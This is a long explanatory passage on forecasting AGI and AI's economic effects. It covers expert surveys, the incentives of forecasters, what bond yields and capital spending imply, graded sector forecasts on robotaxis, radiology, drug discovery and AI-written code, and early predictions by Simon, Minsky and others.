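|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

In the second row, the two groups' medians are close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median changed. The superforecasters evidently doubted that AI could do research projects that long. The experts' median hardly changed, perhaps because many already expected AI to manage such projects.

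The extreme effects included global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about these effects when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, citing physical barriers and human intervention. Much of the disagreement between the two groups was therefore about how quickly intelligence can change the physical world, which is close to the dispute about how AI spreads.

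The exact percentages mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also an unusual group, since all had already spent time forecasting AI, and people who expect AI to matter are more likely to do that.

### Who gains from an early or a late date?

Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also need to raise money, which gives them a reason to predict early dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies with the boldest predictions are often the ones investing the most. This spending is not a reliable check on the leaders' sincerity, because the predictions help raise the money and the spending makes the predictions look credible.

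Much of what outsiders know about AI's contribution to research at AI companies comes from staff who have reason to emphasise it. Companies can also influence the tests used to measure their models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

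Outside commentators have positions to defend too. LeCun promotes his own alternative to language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, and the AI Futures Project is best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Forecasters and laboratory staff often know each other, so a mistake can spread through the whole group and look like independent agreement.

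These interests don't decide everyone's forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu founded a company to automate work and still gave late dates. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project postponed its forecast dates by several years, even though its most famous work was *AI 2027*. Forecasters who sometimes change their minds against their own interests deserve more trust than those who never do.

Too much suspicion of people with a stake in AI can also make forecasts worse. Mowshowitz complains that many forecasters who brought their dates forward in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. These forecasters waited for METR to confirm it. That was reasonable for anyone who could not tell accurate statements from marketing, but it left their forecasts out of date.

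### Forecasts that change what happens

Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips was. Early dates attract money and talented people, which speed up development, while late dates can discourage investment. In 1965 Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry turned his observation into a shared plan, and each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the schedule. Moore later called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

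An early date can also prevent itself from coming true. If governments or companies believe that dangerous AI is a year away, they may regulate it or agree to slow down, as Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want them to. A forecaster therefore has to predict the response as well as the technology. If *s* is the chance of a serious slowdown:

$$P(\text{AGI by 2030}) = (1-s)\,P(\text{AGI by 2030} \mid \text{no slowdown}) + s\,P(\text{AGI by 2030} \mid \text{slowdown})$$

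Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The overall chance is 48%. Then a new model raises the chance without a slowdown to 80%, but also frightens governments enough to make a slowdown 60% likely. The overall chance falls to 44%, even though the forecaster now thinks the technology is progressing faster.

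Two people who agree about the technology can publish different dates because they disagree about politics. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the date would change under different policies. Conditional forecasts are also fairer to score, because a pause in development would not disprove a prediction of AGI by 2028 "if nobody slows down".

### What should interest rates show?

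Bond prices reflect the forecasts of people who can lose money by being wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They define transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

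People save less if they expect to be much richer later, because the money will matter less to them then. They also save less if they expect to be dead. Either way lenders become scarcer and borrowers must offer more. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this with the risk of death included:

$$r = \rho + m + \gamma g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly risk of death, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, there is no added risk of death and *γ* is 1, then growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Share prices are a worse guide, because rapid growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

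Chow and colleagues also found in past data that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than appear in the charts, but Chow and colleagues found similar results using surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low rates at the time that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

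Investors who thought transformative AI merely possible would move rates much less than the 31% example suggests. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that an extra dollar could be worth nothing after an AI catastrophe, and also in a world where everyone already has all they want. If the chance of such an outcome before a bond matures is *p*, the bond loses a fraction *p* of its value. Its yearly yield over *T* years then rises by:

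$$\Delta y = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 2.9 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |
| 50% | 6.9 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |

Milder outcomes would raise yields less. A 25% chance within 30 years would raise the 30-year yield by at most one percentage point, and ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a rise of that size. The 10-year yield is a better test of early dates, because a 50% chance within a decade would raise it noticeably.

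### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Extra money soon loses its value to people if growth mainly gives them more of what they already have, but they may want to save if it brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. Andrews and Farboodi note that models with a growing variety of goods can combine rapid growth with flat or falling real interest rates.

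The gains may also go to people who don't set bond prices. Suppose AI makes shareholders rich while workers, who hold safer savings, fear for their wages. The workers would save more, and real interest rates could fall while the economy boomed. But in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that fear losing out compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which could put strong upward pressure on rates well before any breakthrough.

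In a study revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examined how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only around the 17 releases when the Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier. If investors reasoned as Chow and colleagues expect, good news about AI should have raised yields.

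In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release would have had to lower expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Changes that large, repeated 30 times, are hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives, including a shift of wealth towards people who save more, and conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. But their result makes yields harder to use as a forecast, because it doesn't settle whether good news about AI should raise or lower them.

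The effect may not be robust. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated an earlier version of the analysis and added open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median open release, and the total effect of all releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

### Interest rates and spending in 2026

Real rates rose during 2026. Halperin said in March that the US 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in more than twenty years but still within historical norms, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) reported that on 3 December it was 3.31% and the 10-year real rate was 2.93%. On the simple formula, a 50% chance of an extreme outcome within ten years would alone add more than twice that 10-year rate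 to real rates. So investors either think such an outcome is much less likely than 50% or don't price bonds the way the theory assumes.

Low interest rates are weaker evidence against early AGI than against growth of 30% a year. If a laboratory built AGI in 2028 but it took twenty years to transform the economy, growth might never approach that rate, and interest rates would give little warning. Halperin accepts that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

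The rise in bond yields during 2026 may have little to do with expectations of AGI. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Governments were also borrowing heavily, and investors expected central banks to raise rates. Heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise rates even if savers expect nothing unusual from AI. One analyst quoted by Robertson expects real yields to rise high enough to stop this borrowing.

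The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for rising long-term interest rates. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), Brooks argued in August that US data on saving and investment overwhelmingly supported this explanation. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks found that when AI shares fell sharply in early November, the interest rate investors expected for the decade starting ten years later did not fall with them. It should have fallen if AI had been pushing up long-term rates. But this evidence covers only one week, and investors were worried about data-centre permits and regulation, which need not change anyone's view of what AI will eventually do.

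Capital spending gives a much more optimistic picture than interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had $381 billion of capital spending in 2025 and are forecast to have $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US economic output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. They calculate that AI's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the spending planned up to 2027 to break even.

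That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance per year for two years, which gives a range from 5 to 58 points. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year. Yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people value safe bonds more when they are very unsure about the future. In this model, large bets on AI are compatible with fairly ordinary interest rates.

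The calculation assumes that the companies expect their spending to pay off. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a company may instead spend so much because it fears being ruined if a rival develops AGI first, or because it has few other attractive places to put its money. In either case, the calculation would overstate how much progress the companies expect.

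## What was AI expected to do in particular industries, and what has it done?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but the dates in many forecasts about particular industries have passed. Around 2016, soon after neural networks became good at recognising images and speech, prominent companies and researchers predicted driverless cars and superhuman radiology within about five years. Neither arrived on time in the form most people expected. A 2025 forecast about software also missed its date, but by much less. It may never be clear whether the largest forecasts, about the world economy, were right.

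### A forecast for the year 2030

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) forecast how AI would probably change a typical North American city by 2030, in eight areas that included transport, healthcare and employment. A panel of seventeen experts led by the computer scientist Peter Stone wrote it for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford University hosts. Readers can now partly check the forecast, but any verdict is provisional because most of the predictions use words like "likely" or "soon" without a probability, and four years remain.

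The panel was most confident about transport. It wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" and that people in cities would own fewer cars and live further from work. It cited a Business Insider forecast that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. In 2020, far fewer cars than that could drive without a person ready to take over.

The panel was more cautious in other areas, and its record there is better. It expected the cost of reliable hardware to limit robots to narrow jobs such as delivering packages and cleaning offices. It thought AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and called the replacement of all human jobs within a generation "highly unlikely". It doubted that fully automated radiology would arrive by 2030, but expected AI to help sort and double-check images.

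The panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars, which were already being tested on roads, but its biggest mistake was underestimating how general a single AI system could become. It wrote that each application needs "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", and it expected some older methods to return as researchers ran into the limits of deep learning. It did not foresee the kind of language model that appeared a few years later, which could do many different kinds of work.

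Stanford's next panel published a report in 2021 and added notes to the 2016 one. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021) summarises how the two reports compare but does not grade the forecasts. It mainly covers scope and social harms, many of which were "no longer hypothetical" by then.

### Driverless cars

In August 2016, Ford promised a car with no steering wheel and no pedals within five years. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that the car would start in commercial ride-hailing, with sales to consumers later. Ford also said the car would be available "in high volumes", according to Out-Law News' *Ford targets 2021 for delivering driverless cars for the mass market*. This forecast is unusually easy to score because it specifies a product, a use and a year. Ford missed the target, and in 2022 it closed Argo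 AI, which it had backed to develop the technology.

Other companies made similar plans. The Robot Report wrote in 2018 that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, aimed to launch a commercial taxi service in 2019, and that Uber had planned to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

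Waymo, which began as a project inside Google, came closest. Waymo (2018) said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips in a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build them in the first two years of production. A million trips a day would require each of the 20,000 cars to complete 50, or one every 29 minutes around the clock. Waymo's chief executive called the million-trip figure theoretical.

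Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast that such a service would exist by 2020 would have been right, but the forecasts of scale were wrong. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, or a little over 70,000 a day. Eight years after the announcement, that was about 7% of the million daily trips.

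The cars seem to be safer than human drivers. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figures cover 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). These numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury-causing crashes, and that human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance.

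Waymo has an interest in that result, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, because crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles. A fair comparison must also match the roads and conditions, since Waymo chooses where its cars drive.

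Driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still handle particular situations badly. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The ban will stay in place until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

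Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, though the order applied only to California. Rides on city streets continued. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter counts 15 operating areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

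### Two forecasts of robotaxi growth

Driverless vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert on LEAP's panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, expected the share to double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

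Mayland reasoned that the technology would improve faster than companies could roll it out, because they need factories and money and must satisfy one regulator after another. He also warned that a regulatory backlash after an accident could eliminate a year of growth and dramatically change the forecast.

A rough check favours him so far. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024, and half a million is a little more than three times that. If the ride-hailing market has stayed about the same size, Waymo's share is now around 0.9%. Doubling every year would give 1.1% for 2026, and tripling would give 2.4%. Waymo's competitors would add to the total, but probably not enough to put it on the path to the experts' forecast. For 2030, the median expert forecast 20%, the median member of the public 12% and the median superforecaster 8%.

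### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but there were plenty of radiologists already. Both deadlines have now passed.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions about AI, counts this one as a miss. Its evidence is that the number of US radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. It also cites a persistent shortage and a projection that supply will grow another 25.7% by 2055.

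That evidence refutes Hinton's advice, because a student who took it would have missed a career in a field short of workers. It is weaker evidence against his prediction that AI would be better at the work, because the website's evidence is about whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. A machine could read scans better than a person without reducing the number of radiologists, who also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Cheaper or faster reading could even increase demand for scans.

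Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Steve Lohr, who wrote the article, reported that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models in radiology and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

The Stanford panel, writing in the same year as Hinton's remark, predicted the outcome much better. It said that recognising a liver in an image is easy compared with judging whether a slightly darker smudge in it might be cancer, and that strict rules govern such judgements. It expected AI to begin with sorting images and second-level checks. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues used AI in almost exactly this way, to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists and which needed only one. The radiologists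 found at least as many cancers as with the usual double reading, with 44% fewer readings.

### Prescribing and drug discovery

In Utah, AI can now legally do a small part of a doctor's job. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, *Becker's Hospital Review* reported. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

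The Stanford panel blamed slow regulators for much of the delay in medical AI. One answer is Utah's approach of permitting a narrow task and loosening supervision as evidence accumulates. Since acne treatment rarely causes serious harm, even complete success would not show how soon regulators might let AI prescribe riskier drugs.

In drug discovery, AI can shorten the design of a molecule far more easily than the trials that follow. In January 2020, the British company Exscientia announced that a drug it had designed with AI was about to enter human trials. The design stage had taken less than a year, compared with the usual four or five. Exscientia's partner dropped the drug after its first trial. The faster design stage was useful because it led to this disappointing result sooner, but it did not produce a new medicine.

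This delay makes drug approvals fairly easy to forecast for the next few years and very hard to forecast for 2040. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* bases its outlook for approvals up to 2030 on drugs already in the pipeline. LEAP asked what share of 2040 sales revenue from recently approved US drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected 25% of sales to come from AI-discovered drugs by 2040. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Some of this gap may come from different readings of the word "discovered". By 2040 nearly every laboratory might use AI somewhere in its search for a drug, and panelists could reasonably disagree about how much help counts.

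Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts on this question, with a median of 45%. The public's median was 15%. Superforecasters usually expect less progress than experts, and the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger points out that drug discovery is the only setting in which they expected more.

LEAP also asked how rapid AI progress could affect health. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists possible benefits that include a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. Because these figures assume rapid progress, they are much more optimistic than an ordinary forecast would be.

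### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline was September 2025 and the second was March 2026.

AI Forecast Ledger marks the 90% forecast as missed, which seems right for the software industry as a whole. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote close to 30% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at the end of 2024. That share would have had to triple within nine months for the forecast to come true.

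Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but he was roughly right about his own company. In October 2025 he said AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of its customers. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. A forecast limited to those companies would have looked accurate, but many listeners thought he meant programmers everywhere.

The share of code also says less about programmers' jobs than it appears to. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's time, and that AI takes over 90% of that at no cost. The programmer still spends the other 70% on design, meetings and testing, so the speed-up is:

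$$\frac{1}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.10} = \frac{1}{0.73} \approx 1.37$$

A company could therefore reach Amodei's 90% and get only about 37% more work from each programmer. The gain is smaller if people spend extra time checking the AI's code, and it becomes much larger only when AI also takes over design and testing, as the newest agents increasingly do.

The same website grades Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as another miss. By September 2026 it had graded five forecasts, only one of them as correct. It deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts in general come true.

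### How to arrive at $15.7 trillion

In 2017 the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, making it as much as 14% larger than it would otherwise be. About $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity, and $9.1 trillion from people buying more because AI had made products better or more personal. PwC first projected how AI would affect particular industries, then used a model of the whole economy to estimate how these effects would spread through prices, wages and trade.

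Later estimates define the gain differently. In 2023, McKinsey added up the value of 63 possible uses of generative AI and calculated that they could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. This is an estimate of potential value, with no date by which the world is expected to reach it. In the same year, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years.

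The economist Daron Acemoglu produced a much lower figure in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment do not explain, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The core of the calculation is short:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of tasks AI can affect} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{cost saving}$$

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 20% of tasks, that about 23% of those would be worth automating, and that the saving on each would be about 14.4%, which multiply to a productivity gain of 0.66%. If half of the affected tasks were worth automating and the saving on each were 30%, the same formula would give a gain of 3%, more than four times as large.

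Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision. His forecast therefore reasonably describes what AI of that period would do once it had spread. It is less useful for predicting 2034, because AI agents can now do work that no system could do in 2024. The high estimates have the opposite weakness, since they tend to assume that companies will adopt whatever becomes possible.

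PwC's forecast will come due in four years, but nobody will be able to score it properly. The gain is a difference between two numbers:

$$\text{gain from AI in 2030} = \text{actual output} - \text{output without AI}$$

Statisticians will be able to measure output in 2030, but they can only guess what it would have been without AI. PwC's figures imply about $112 trillion. If that guess is wrong by half a percentage point of growth a year from 2017 to 2030, the error is about $7.5 trillion, or nearly half of the gain PwC forecast. PwC could not have foreseen the pandemic, which disrupted growth by far more than that in a single year. The words "up to" make the forecast even harder to refute, since any smaller gain is consistent with it.

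### Jobs, output and investment in 2026

A fall in employment would be easier to detect than a gain in output, but the evidence is still mixed. *HRD America* reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and that payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Fortune*. The bank also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Neither of Goldman's figures is large for the US economy, and companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

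Layoff counts would not include people whom companies never hired. In a report that Axios covered in November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations suggest AI as a possible cause. LEAP's median expert had expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, which could still happen despite the recent decline.

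AI's effect on employment is likely to appear first among young workers, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount has not visibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

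Even the American result has another possible explanation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* discusses earlier research by the same three economists, in which entry-level hiring fell while affected workers' wages rose. If employers simply wanted fewer young workers, wages should have fallen too. Wages could have risen because fewer people were available for these jobs, or because employers kept only the most skilled workers.

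AI has clearly affected output through spending on data centres and equipment. The economist Jason Furman estimated that 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025 came from information-processing equipment and software. After allowing for what the economy would have done without the boom, he put AI's share of growth at about half. But this spending went into building AI, while the forecasts by PwC and Acemoglu concern the benefits of using it. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it.

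The median expert in LEAP's survey expected annual private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. Five large American companies alone are forecast to spend almost three times the 2030 figure on capital projects in 2026. The experts were not necessarily wrong, because their question used a measure that leaves out spending by publicly traded companies and the construction of data centres.

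### LEAP's other forecasts

LEAP's questions about particular fields are easier to score than those about economic totals, because most name a statistic that somebody already collects. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Quantity | Starting level | Experts | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | Superforecasters 8%, public 12% |
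| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% | Public 10% |
| US electricity used by AI, 2030 | 1% | 7% | Superforecasters lower |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day, 2030 | 6% | 15% | Not reported |
| Papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI, 2030 | 3% (2022) | 30% | Public 20% |
| Sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | Not reported | 25% | Superforecasters 45%, public 15% |

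The experts expected rapid growth in all of these, and were usually more optimistic than the public. Even their cautious estimates were well above the starting level. For work hours, the median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9% in 2030.

The starting level for work hours was uncertain. Panelists saw a figure of 2%, but the economists who produced it later widened their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and LEAP's organisers now use the midpoint of 4.1%. People who thought they were forecasting a ninefold increase were therefore forecasting an increase of about four and a half times. Some would presumably have given a higher number if they had known the starting level might be higher, so this forecast could turn out too low even if the experts correctly judged how fast AI use would grow.

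Across all the questions that let panelists give a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. The medians of 18% and 25% don't show how much the experts disagreed or how unsure each one was.

### Does capability arrive early and adoption late?

Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Laboratories develop capabilities quickly, but regulators, factories and habits limit how fast the world uses them. If this is generally true, forecasters should tend to predict new capabilities later than they arrive and widespread use earlier than it happens.

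Medicine is the clearest example of practical results lagging behind what AI can do. AI could help read scans years before most hospitals had reorganised around it, and it can propose a molecule long before anyone knows whether the molecule is a safe drug. Forecasters can also miss a capability altogether, as the Stanford panel did when it failed to expect general-purpose language models.

Driving doesn't fit this pattern, because the capability was late too. Ford had no finished self-driving car awaiting regulatory approval in 2021. Handling rare events turned out to be much harder than driving well in ordinary traffic, and Waymo's cars still drove into construction zones after hundreds of millions of miles. California imposed the ban because of something the cars could not yet do reliably, so it reflects a limit in capability rather than slow adoption. The difficulty of handling rare events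 could also delay AGI under any definition that requires success at every task or in every occupation.

Software is an exception to these delays. AI companies began using their models on their own code almost as soon as the models were good enough, and Amodei's forecast failed mainly because other companies were slower. Programmers need no licence to use a new tool, they can test its output easily, and those at AI companies get the newest models first. AI research shares most of these advantages, so the long delays before hospitals and taxis used what AI could do are weak evidence that AI laboratories will face similar delays.

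These comparisons all depend on which forecasts people remember. A bold prediction that failed, like Hinton's, makes a better story than a cautious one that came true, so the Stanford panel's correct forecast about radiology is much less famous. Lists of failed forecasts from 2016 also leave out developments that hardly anyone predicted, such as a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people would use.

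## How did earlier predictions of human-level AI turn out?

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every deadline before 2020 passed without it. But many writers misdate the most famous failed prediction, Marvin Minsky denied making the one people most often quote against him, and the best-known study of old forecasts contains a spreadsheet error.

### Simon and Minsky

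Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which meant by 1980. Many writers, including RealClearHistory in *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), date the prediction to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book.

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, face-to-face services and less routine problem-solving. But people can have a comparative advantage at a task and still be worse at it than machines. If a machine types ten times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast, it makes sense for the machine to type and the person to dig. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was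 therefore about as strong as its wording suggests, and it was wrong.

Simon's forecast about jobs did better. He expected people to keep work that needs flexible problem-solving, skilled hands and senses, or legs that can cross rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the chapter's predictions held up remarkably well.

Simon had already given some dates in a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, which predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within about ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much these well-informed authors expected in that time. IBM's Deep Blue first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years late. Some early researchers had believed that a program able to master chess would have captured the core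 of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot, quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. The article also misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach reports that Minsky's colleagues thought fifteen years more realistic, but that claim also depends on his reporting.

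Minsky's own writing is safer to cite. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or by about the 1990s. That forecast was also wrong, though by less than the one in *Life*.

### Other forecasts from the same years

The mathematician I. J. Good gave his forecasts as ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone built one within a century, would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. The two targets differ, but over those 11 years his central date became about 15 years later.

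Some of their contemporaries were much more doubtful. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons.

The first known survey suggests that many computer scientists shared the doubters' view. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50. The first two groups' deadlines passed in 1992 and 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic. Even so, they were more cautious than the most widely quoted forecasters. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*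 puts the survey's median forecast at fifty years, which is longer than the median in most surveys taken since 2005.

### The AI winters

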